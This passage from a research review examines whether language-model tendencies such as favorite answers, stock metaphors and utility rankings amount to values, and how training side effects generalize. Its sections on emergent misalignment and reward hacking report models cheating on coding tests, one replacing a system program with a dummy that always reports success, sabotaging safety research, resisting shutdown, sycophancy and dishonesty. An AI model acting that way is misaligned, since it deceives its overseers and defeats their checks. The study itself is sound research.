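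We can think of a value as a lasting tendency to favor some kinds of outcome over others, which shapes many different decisions. A tendency like that should pass four tests:

- It survives rewording. A model that favors honesty when the question is in English but not when it is in French is responding to the words.
- It appears across unrelated tasks. Someone who values honesty fills in tax returns truthfully and also tells friends the truth.
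- It orders options consistently. If the model prefers A to B and B to C, it doesn't also prefer C to A.
- It persists at a cost, so the model sometimes gives up other things it pursues.

The most useful test for telling a value from a tie-breaker is whether the disposition holds when following it means giving up something else. A tie-breaker settles choices in which nothing else is at stake, so we can't learn from those choices whether it would hold if something were. A shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup would presumably take the right-hand one if it were ten cents cheaper. If the shopper kept paying extra for left-hand cans, we would start to think the position mattered to them.

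All four tests are matters of degree, since people's preferences also shift with wording and are sometimes circular. Consistent ordering doesn't require ranking every pair of options. The person torn between the law and the clarinet still has values, and a gap in a ranking is less of a problem than a cycle. Passing one test isn't enough, since someone who feels compelled to wash their hands forty times a day gives up a lot to do it but may not value it at all.

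Researchers can run the rewording, unrelated-task and ordering tests from behavior alone. Testing whether a model will give up other things it pursues to act on a disposition also relies on behavior, but researchers must know what those things are and whether the model could have acted differently. They need evidence from inside the network to tell whether a tendency that appears in many tasks comes from one general motivation or a loose collection of narrower drives. They would have to find a representation behind the choices, change it, and see whether choices in unrelated tasks change too.

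### Favorite numbers and letters

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a benchmark of 200 tasks that ask a model to choose at random among equivalent options. Half the tasks use text and half use images. Seven models did each task 50 times without reasoning first. The score is the entropy of the choices divided by its maximum,

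−Σ p ln p / ln K,

where p is the share of trials in which the model chose a given option and K is the number of options. An even split scores 1, always choosing the same option scores 0, and an 84–16 split between heads and tails scores 0.63. On the English text tasks, average scores ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5.

Many of the favorites changed with the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered "tails" to a coin toss in English, Chinese and Spanish, but answered "heads" in 90 percent of the French trials. GPT-5.1 chose heads 84 percent of the time in English and chose almost evenly in Chinese. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the labels A to D with shapes, Greek letters or random codes, the models favored some of the new labels over others.

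Some preferences were more stable. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw four pictures of the same rose, one of them blurred too slightly for people to notice. It picked the blurred rose in 44 of 50 English trials and all 50 Chinese trials. The preference appears in both languages, but it would be strange to say that the model values blur.

A model may stick to these favorites when it is supposed to choose at random because it values them, or because it can't choose at random without help, as people often can't. Giving it a random number generator would be a better test. A model that valued the number 7 would avoid using the generator or override its result, while a model with only a habit would report whatever number came up.

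The preference for an option label looks even more like a tie-breaker. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and required the answer "A" or "B". When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference. In support, they found that averaging over both orders greatly improved the fit of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model prefers it.

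A constant pull toward one letter would explain the same pattern. Suppose the log-odds of choosing an outcome are u + b when its label is A and u − b when its label is B, where u is the model's preference for that outcome and b is the pull of the letter. If b is 3 and u is 0, the model answers "A" 95 percent of the time in either order. If b stays at 3 and u is 6, the model picks the better outcome at least 95 percent of the time in either order, so the letter hardly matters. The preference for a letter therefore fails the cost test under both explanations. But averaging over both orders can hide weak preferences under a constant pull. If u is 1 and b is still 3, the model picks the better outcome only 55 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 percent if the letters had no pull.

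### Stock names and rivers of time

Suppose a model calls nearly every scientist in its stories Elena. The habit could be limited to that name, or it could be part of a broader leaning about what scientists are like. The closest large study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), covers other kinds of open-ended writing. It collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar they were, on a scale where unrelated responses score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, models from many developers wrote that time is a river.

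The similarity scores overstate how often models have the same idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 percent of pairs scored that high under a sampling method meant to increase variety, so a smaller effect remains.

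A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 percent of a set from the original study. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Nobody knows how often people today would do so in the same task. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

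The models use their most common ideas less often when a prompt asks for something unusual. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 percent of the classifiable responses to a plain prompt, but only about 35 percent when the prompt asked for a startling poet's imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious choice. If a model valued rivers, such requests would reduce its use of them by less than this, so the preference for rivers is a writing habit. A stock name is also a writing habit if it disappears as easily when a user asks for an unusual one.

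These results don't show that the habit came from a choice that training left open. The agreement between models suggests a shared influence rather than chance, but Jiang and colleagues don't settle whether that influence comes from pretraining, alignment, memorized text or models training on one another's output. Reward models are one possible link to training. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each response and found that reward models' scores matched the ratings less closely when responses were similar in quality. They argue that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, which would push a policy toward one of them.

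However, agreement would fall in such a comparison even if the reward models were no less accurate. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an error with the same spread as quality itself. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. Among responses whose quality varies half as much, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the errors are the same size. The drop is therefore weak evidence that reward models have particular trouble with ties.

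### Consistent rankings of outcomes

A consistent ranking of things that matter would be stronger evidence of values. Mazeika and colleagues looked for one by asking 23 models to compare pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty, or AIs gaining the right to own property. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times with the options in each order. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent.

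For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings also stayed largely the same when the researchers changed the language, phrasing, punctuation or option labels, or asked the question after a long software task. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time. The rankings partly pass the tests for rewording, ordering and unrelated tasks, although the open-ended questions still asked for a preference.

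Consistent ordering is limited evidence of values. A program that ranked the 500 outcomes alphabetically would never produce a cycle. A language model could likewise rank outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sound, without any tendency to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

The networks' internal activity also provides some evidence. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple models, to predict an outcome's place in the ranking from this activity. In larger models, the probes did nearly as well as the utilities fitted to the choices themselves. This shows that the activity contains information about the ranking, but not that it causes the choices. A probe might instead succeed by detecting a pleasant tone.

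Fine-tuning comes closer to a causal test. When Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73 to 91 percent. The rate at which it named its highest-ranked option in open-ended answers fell from 37 to 30 percent, which suggests that those answers partly followed the new ranking. But the old and new rankings overlapped a good deal, so some answers would have matched the new ranking even if training had not changed them.

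The study's most striking result is that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If a is the same for two countries, N₁ lives in one are worth as much as N₂ lives in the other when

N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a).

When a is 0.1, a gap of 0.23 between the two values of b gives an exchange rate of ten to one, but when a is 1, the same gap gives a rate of 1.26 to one. A shocking exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference between countries combined with a weak response to the number of lives.

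In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale that forced a preference, the model again favored some countries. On a five-point scale that added "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison. They conclude that such answers are largely a response to the question's format and do not reveal stable preferences.

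GPT-4o's neutral answers don't prove that it is indifferent, because a prejudiced person might also claim to have no preference. If it is indifferent, the forced choices show only how it breaks ties. If training merely taught it that "no preference" is the acceptable answer, the forced choices may show more than that. Researchers could test this by asking, for instance, whether the model would save fewer lives in order to save them in a country it favors.

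Ordinary survey answers are less stable than the rankings in *Utility Engineering*. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion questions and varied only the order of the answer scale or whether the models replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. The researchers also had the models compare cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

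*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the usual assumption that inconsistent choices are noise around a single ranking. The inconsistencies have a structure that such noise would not produce, even when the prompt and the order of options are held fixed. This rules out a single ranking, but the models could still have values, since people also judge different things by different standards. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize models' numerical judgments of what a person wants, such as how much that person would pay for an item. Because those judgments are about someone else, they are better evidence about the method's reliability than about the models' own values.

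### Do models work for what they prefer?

If a model cares about an outcome, it should be willing to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured each model's ranking of outcomes, which predicted 94.4 percent of new pairwise choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor had promised to fund.

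| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked rather than a low-ranked outcome as the prize | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" rather than "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome as the prize rather than no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges would have noticed. This is strong evidence against the idea that a consistent ranking automatically motivates a model. However, a direct request for effort is easier to act on than an incentive whose relevance the model has to work out, and the models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed.

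But the models did produce worse work when the prize was harmful. Developers train models to avoid harm, so in this experiment a tendency that training deliberately rewards affected the work, while each model's own ranking of countries, religions, animals and policies did not. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference may therefore affect a model's advice even if it doesn't make the model work harder.

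### Choices where written principles run out

Developers publish specifications for how their models should behave, but these can't anticipate every conflict between principles. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used such conflicts to compare 12 models. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines, paired values from a list of 3,307 and generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user asks about charging different prices in regions with different incomes, which sets fairness against business goals.

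For each request, a language model wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it), then placed all 12 answers on it. In more than 70,000 cases, the models diverged substantially. Claude models tended to put more weight on ethical responsibility, Gemini models on emotional depth, and OpenAI models on efficiency. Some values, such as business effectiveness, showed no clear pattern by developer.

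This study offers the section's best evidence of tendencies that appear across unrelated tasks. It also involves a tradeoff, because favoring one legitimate value means giving up some of another. Its main weakness is that language models wrote the requests and identified the values in the answers, so the models' own biases could affect the results.

The study also roughly estimates how often a specification leaves such choices open. Five of the models came from OpenAI, and three language models judged whether their answers complied with OpenAI's specification. In a sample of 1,000 requests on which those five disagreed strongly, all five answers were judged compliant 17.9 percent of the time. For example, all five models refused to explain how to build a gun at home for self-defense, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. All five answers failed on another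 5.1 percent of the requests, often because the principles contradicted one another, compared with 1.1 percent in a random sample.

Two answers that comply with a specification may still have earned different rewards in training, so these cases aren't necessarily ties. Zhang and colleagues mention pretraining data, alignment data and the specifications as possible sources of the differences between developers, but don't separate their effects.

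### Which tendencies come closest?

Christian and colleagues traced much of reward models' leaning toward "freedom" or "love" to the base model, but they didn't test whether it affects decisions. Reward models also only score answers, so any value would have to show up in the policy they are used to train.

The balance between honesty and kindness that Murthy and colleagues measured is a stronger candidate for a value, because a trade-off is a kind of test of what a model will give up. A model that tells a friend the cake was terrible gives up some kindness to be honest. The difference between Qwen and Llama also largely survived preference training, but we don't know whether a model that is blunt about a friend's cake is also blunt in a medical consultation or a code review.

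OLMo 3's sycophancy may be the strongest candidate for a leftover disposition that counts as a value. Blank and colleagues traced it to the choice of models that wrote the preference data, and it leads the model to get some answers wrong. But a model that gives in to "Are you sure?" may value pleasing users, or it may only have little confidence in its answers. If it values pleasing users, we would expect it to also overpraise bad essays and echo users' political opinions.

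| Tendency | Survives rewording? | Appears in unrelated tasks? | Persists at a cost? | Traced to an open training choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite side of a coin | No | No evidence | Not properly tested | No |
| Preferred option letter | No | Only in multiple-choice formats | No | No |
| Time as a river | Partly | No evidence | Partly | No |
| Ranking of lives by country | Only when forced to choose | Did not improve written work | No evidence | No |
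| "Freedom" over "love" | Across similar questions | Not tested | Not tested | Probably, through the base model |
| Honesty against kindness | Not established | Not tested | Yes, within the task | Partly, through the base model |
| Sycophancy in OLMo 3 | Across several challenges | Not tested | Yes, in accuracy | Yes, through the preference data |

### Habits in choices that matter

One view is that most of these tendencies are sampling habits or products of the question's format, and that calling them values leads us to imagine motives that aren't there. The evidence supports this for coins, letters and rivers. It also supports caution about calling rankings of human lives values. GPT-4o's rankings disappeared when it could answer "no preference", and other models' rankings did not improve their work.

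Others would reply that a habit that decides consequential choices acts as a value, whatever its origin. Suppose a company has a model choose between equally qualified applicants, and the model always picks the one whose letter stresses individual achievement. After ten thousand such choices, applicants who stressed teamwork have lost every one of those jobs. The effect on them is the same whether the model values individualism or only has a habit of picking that kind of letter.

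Each view seems right about a different question. To judge how much harm a tendency does, we need to know how often it decides something important, and the four tests add little. The tests are more useful for predicting what would happen if the company tried to fix the problem. If the preference is only a tie-breaker, letting the model report a tie and then drawing lots should remove its effect. If the model values individual achievement, it may stop reporting ties and start finding reasons why the same applicants are better qualified.

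## How leftover dispositions carry over to new situations

A hiring model that always prefers letters about individual achievement would do less harm if the preference stayed within hiring. The fourth step of the argument is that such dispositions carry over to new situations in ways that nobody chose. This step combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a disposition spreads beyond the context in which training produced it. The second is that the model's designers did not foresee this. The third is that no available method could have predicted it, which would be much worse, because developers could not solve the problem by checking more carefully.

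### How much to learn from bad code

The best-known case of a disposition spreading to new situations is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

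The researchers put the flaws into the data deliberately, so training did not reward secure and insecure code equally. But the data didn't determine how much the model should learn from the flaws. "Write insecure code when someone asks for code" fits every example, and so does "be an assistant that harms people behind their backs". The two solutions differ only on questions that don't appear in the training data.

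Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why models end up with the broader solution. They worked mainly with datasets of bad advice, such as harmful medical answers. They found that a model can learn to give bad medical advice while behaving well elsewhere, but they had to add a KL penalty for changing its answers outside medicine. The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, meaning it reached a lower training loss for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable, meaning it held up better when the researchers disturbed it with random noise.

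A linear example shows why efficiency matters. Suppose training has to raise the log-odds of a flawed answer by 5 on medical questions. It can do so through a general weight g, which affects all questions, or a narrow weight n, which affects only medical ones. If the general feature is twice as strong in the network, the requirement is

2g + n = 5.

The narrow weight alone would have to reach n = 5, and the general weight alone g = 2.5. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, is g = 2 and n = 1, and gradient descent starting from zero reaches that combination. This raises the log-odds of a flawed answer on questions outside medicine by 2g = 4. If the log-odds began at −5, the probability of a flawed answer rises from under 1 percent to 27 percent, even though the training data contained no such questions.

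A training run of limited length fits the data better with the general solution, so the tie is not quite perfect. This preference comes from how the network represents things, not from anything in the data about other topics.

This carry-over also seems hard to prevent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using different schedules for raising and lowering the step size. They looked for a run that fit the advice at least as well as another but behaved clearly better elsewhere, and found none. However, they tested only one model and one dataset, and changing the step size is a fairly mild intervention compared with penalizing behavior outside the training task.

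The broader lesson a model learns can be harmless. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on old bird names, and it answered as if it lived in the 19th century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues count six such datasets in that work, with side effects including historical personas and a pro-Israel slant. They note that the effects don't always reappear when researchers repeat the training.

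### A new character, or nearby questions?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute one account of these results, that training selects a different character for the model to play. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far each model's internal activity on each test question was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the questions that had been closest to the training prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models without the harmful training.

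The correlation probably overstates somewhat how well the method works. Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out differences between individual questions, and they reported the network layer that gave the best result. For three of the four training datasets, the questions closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, so the model had more room to say something harmful.

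When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code without changing its content, a model trained on the code was much less misaligned on the usual questions than one trained on the original advice. Across models and datasets, using a code format instead of advice reduced the effect by 52.5 percent on average. Earlier work had found that models trained on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same internal "misalignment direction". In an OLMo model, Li and colleagues found similar directions for medical and financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

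A model with a system prompt telling it to be evil misbehaves just as much on questions far from medicine, so fine-tuning evidently doesn't do the same thing as such a prompt. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning completely switches the model's character. It is weaker evidence against a tie between narrow and general solutions, since a model can settle anywhere between the two. In the linear example, if the general feature is weaker in questions far from medicine, the flaw will be weaker there too.

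The instructions present during training also seem to affect how far a behavior carries over. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned a behavior under a fixed system prompt. The further the prompt took the model from its default persona, the less the behavior spread to other contexts. The pattern held across four behaviors and two models, though its strength varied between datasets.

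Measurements of emergent misalignment are unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which changing the judge or threshold substantially changed the results for the same answers, and points out that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, longer test prompts changed the measured rate considerably. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but the researchers found that response length largely explained the apparent recovery.

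Some of the effect may also be forgetting, meaning that further training of any kind weakens a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Training on the downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as we would expect if the model learned something from their faults. But training on the upvoted answers caused some too, and it is hard to see what bad character a model could have inferred from those.

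### Cheating that stayed close to home

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved maliciously in other situations. Anthropic first trained the model on documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked. In tests, the model went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users.

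A 2026 experiment with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b had a very different result. The researchers trained both models only by reinforcement learning, on a wide range of coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. In one environment where the tests were hard to tamper with, GPT-OSS replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success.

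The cheating spread, but not far. Both models cheated more than before on new tasks that resembled the training tasks or had an obvious score, including a chess game. On other tasks, they often tried one trick and gave up, or never looked for a way to cheat. Training caused essentially no increase in misalignment on six tests of sabotage, deception of trainers and similar behavior. The researchers also told GPT-OSS during training that cheating was completely unacceptable, hoping that its disobedience would generalize into worse behavior, but it didn't.

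The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because both became broadly misaligned when the same researchers fine-tuned them on harmful examples. Several other explanations are possible:

- Unlike Anthropic's model, these two had read no documents about the cheats beforehand. Such documents might lead a model to treat cheating as a single trait, connected with a malicious character.
- They needed many different cheats, so they may have learned a collection of tricks where a model with one or two reliable cheats would learn to be a cheater.
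- Nearly all the tasks were software tasks, and the habit may have stayed close to them. This can't be the whole story, because Anthropic also trained its model on coding tasks.
- Earlier safety training might have separated cheating from malice before the experiment began.

The difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may also matter. Fine-tuning on somebody else's text makes a model reproduce responses it would rarely write, and changing the model's character is an efficient way to make all of them more likely. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so training can strengthen a cheat the model already tries without changing much else. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment changed too many things at once to test it. Longer or better-tuned training might also have produced a more general drive to seek reward.

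### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that nobody intended, unlike the flaws studied in laboratory experiments, which researchers usually introduce deliberately. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, mostly in metaphors. The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4.

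Mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. The rest came from training. OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward for being nerdy was higher for the responses with creatures.

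The reward favored mentioning goblins, so by the earlier test, a model that stopped mentioning them would have lost reward, at least when it was playing the Nerdy character. But OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, and the habit spread to responses without them. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The Nerdy reward didn't determine whether an ordinary answer should mention goblins, so the spread is a much better example of an open choice than the habit itself. OpenAI doesn't report whether its other rewards favored or penalized goblin mentions, so even the choice in ordinary answers may not have been completely open.

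The results on system prompts suggest that the habit spread so easily because a playful, enthusiastic mentor resembles ChatGPT's ordinary manner. Behavior learned in a persona close to the default tends to spread more.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's responses, the company used some of those responses for supervised fine-tuning, and this strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

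A small share of the data can create such a habit. Bhalla and colleagues deliberately added mentions of goblins to the responses for 5 percent of the prompts in each of two datasets, one used for fine-tuning and one containing preference data. Goblins then appeared in about half of the trained model's responses to a standard set of test questions.

There is less evidence that habits grow on their own when models learn from their own output. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), traits rarely grew stronger from one round of fine-tuning to the next. When the researchers repeated a case of growth with new random seeds, the growth usually disappeared. Sycophancy grew again in 5 of 10 repetitions, and only when they kept the original starting model. In OpenAI's loop, a reward reinforced the habit, which may be why it kept growing.

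### A costly lesson in business

The goblins were mostly harmless, but a second deployed model, Claude Opus 4.7, developed worse behavior, including dishonesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to this misaligned behavior. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8.

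Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but worse at business. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at the highest effort setting, while Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992. Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals.

Anthropic gives too little detail to tell whether the reward favored dishonesty. If misleading a supplier earned more in training, the model learned dishonesty from the reward. If honest and dishonest negotiators did equally well, something else made the model dishonest. The drop in income when the training was removed fits the first explanation but doesn't establish it, because the model also lost useful lessons about spotting scams.

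### Reading preference data before training

Neither company foresaw these effects, but they may have been foreseeable. OpenAI found the cause with a simple check, comparing the scores of similar responses with and without a certain word. It could have run this check before training, but only if someone had thought to test for mentions of goblins.

Bhalla and colleagues have a method that doesn't require anyone to think of the behavior first. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts such as religious texts or refusals. For feature g in preference pair i, they compute

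b = 1 if g is active only in the preferred response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise.

They group related features, average b over each group, and compare the average within a cluster of similar preference pairs to the average in the rest of the dataset. A high value means the raters' choices favor the concept in that part of the data, so DPO should make the model express it more. The comparison matters because preferred responses tend to be longer, which can make many features look as if raters favored them.

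They tested the forecasts by using DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the preference data from the OLMo 3 project. The forecasts accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R-squared of 0.9). One forecast was that the model would refuse fewer unsafe requests, because parts of the data favored compliance. After training, the model did score lower on a test of safety refusals.

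A second version of the method looks for behavior tied to particular types of prompt. It was less accurate, with an R-squared of 0.58, partly because some of these prompt types made up only about 0.1 percent of the data. Still, it correctly pointed to more sycophancy about speculative physics and more links in answers on sensitive topics.

The 0.9 figure measures how well the method forecasts changes on Dolci's own prompts, which is easier than forecasting behavior in new situations. The method is also of little use for a silent feature. Because b is always 0 for such a feature, the method predicts no change, but the feature could still shift along with others, as sycophancy apparently did in OLMo 3.

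### Forecasting behavior in new situations

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set a harder task. A forecaster sees a fine-tuning dataset, a description of a model and a type of failure, such as deception, and must estimate the probability that training the model on the data will clearly increase that failure. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. They held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the test.

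Each forecaster's score was how often a randomly chosen case where the failure increased got a higher probability than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The model about to be trained, forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |
| The best of 17 leading models, with only a prompt (Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
| An open model trained on the benchmark | 0.682 |
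| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four extra signals | 0.785 |
| The same four signals, combined by a simple statistical model | 0.801 |

The statistical model uses four signals: how often the failure appeared in other training runs, how strongly the dataset pushes toward that failure, how strongly it pushes toward any misbehavior, and how often the model being trained already fails that way. A language model estimates the second and third by reading a sample of the dataset. The statistical model relies almost entirely on the third, the general push toward misbehavior, which fits the finding that flaws tend to spread.

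A score of 0.801 is well above chance, but the forecasts are still rough. When the failure increased in exactly half the test cases, the best forecaster was right 69.7 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation. Every dataset also had only about 1,000 examples.

Suppose a forecaster is right 70 percent of the time both when a side effect will appear and when it won't. In the benchmark, about 22 percent of the cases involved a clear increase, so a warning would be correct

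(0.22 × 0.7) / (0.22 × 0.7 + 0.78 × 0.3) ≈ 40 percent

of the time. If the side effect appeared in only 1 percent of cases, a warning would be correct about 2 percent of the time. That might do for choosing which datasets to test further, but no developer would throw away a useful dataset on such evidence.

Other researchers have used a model's internal activity to forecast the side effects of training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) used this approach on data that covertly instilled a preference for pandas. The forecast had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct showing the preference 23.2 percent of the time, but the rate after training was 63.4 percent. The forecast was right about the direction of the change but much too low about its size. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings gave no warning. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a model's activity before harmful fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50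 percent of the variation in how well it behaved on different questions afterward.

These methods use the training data or the model's activity. Knowing which models generated the data can also help, as it did in the sycophancy experiments with OLMo 3.

### Datasets built to surprise people

Ye and colleagues searched for datasets whose side effects people would not expect. Their program generated small datasets of ordinary-looking prompts and responses, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on each, and looked for datasets that produced one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving. It favored datasets that resembled real training data and whose effects other language models failed to predict. The search produced 6,575 datasets. One consists of everyday questions with nothing distressing in them, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

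They then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the behavior each would cause. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right 63 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, because many of the datasets cause several of the behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 percent of the time on the same datasets.

The 86 percent figure overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol could identify behaviors from the data. When the model didn't name the intended behavior, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which happened to be a side effect of 67 percent of the datasets in the study. If only the intended behavior counts, the model was right 57 percent of the time and the researchers 21 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Even by that stricter standard, the model found information in the data that most experts missed.

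The side effects also seem to depend mostly on the data. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the same datasets, 72 percent of the datasets produced the behavior in all five. The figure was only 53 percent for datasets that had fooled every AI judge, so the most surprising effects depend more on the particular model and are harder to forecast from the data alone. Because the search selected for surprising effects, these results don't show how often ordinary training data has effects that experts would miss.

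### Unpredicted or unpredictable?

Researchers and developers have generally not predicted how dispositions carry over to new situations. According to Soligo, Turner and colleagues, experts surveyed before emergent misalignment was published failed to anticipate it. OpenAI learned about the goblins from complaints and odd conversations, and Anthropic discovered only after training a model that its business training encouraged dishonesty.

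The side effects of training are partly predictable. Distance from the training data predicts much of where harmful behavior will appear, and the best forecasts of whether it will appear at all are clearly better than chance. Most of these methods date from 2026, so it is too early to conclude that side effects can't be foreseen. However, most of the successes so far involve small datasets and behaviors that someone had already named.

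Some uncertainty may remain even with better methods. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers took copies of a model from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly over the course of pretraining. Nobody could have predicted those reversals by reading the code. A developer would have to run a small version of the fine-tuning on the model and test the result, which would reveal the side effect before release, but only after some training.

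## Training on ties and other ways to settle open choices deliberately

When developers forecast a side effect that comes from an open choice, they can either teach the model that neither option is better, or pick an option and train the model toward it. The most developed way of teaching indifference is tie training, which Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* as a remedy for spurious features. Developers collect pairs of equally good responses, choose the "winner" of each pair by coin flip, and add the pairs to their ordinary preference data, without changing the DPO loss.

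### Where spurious weight comes from

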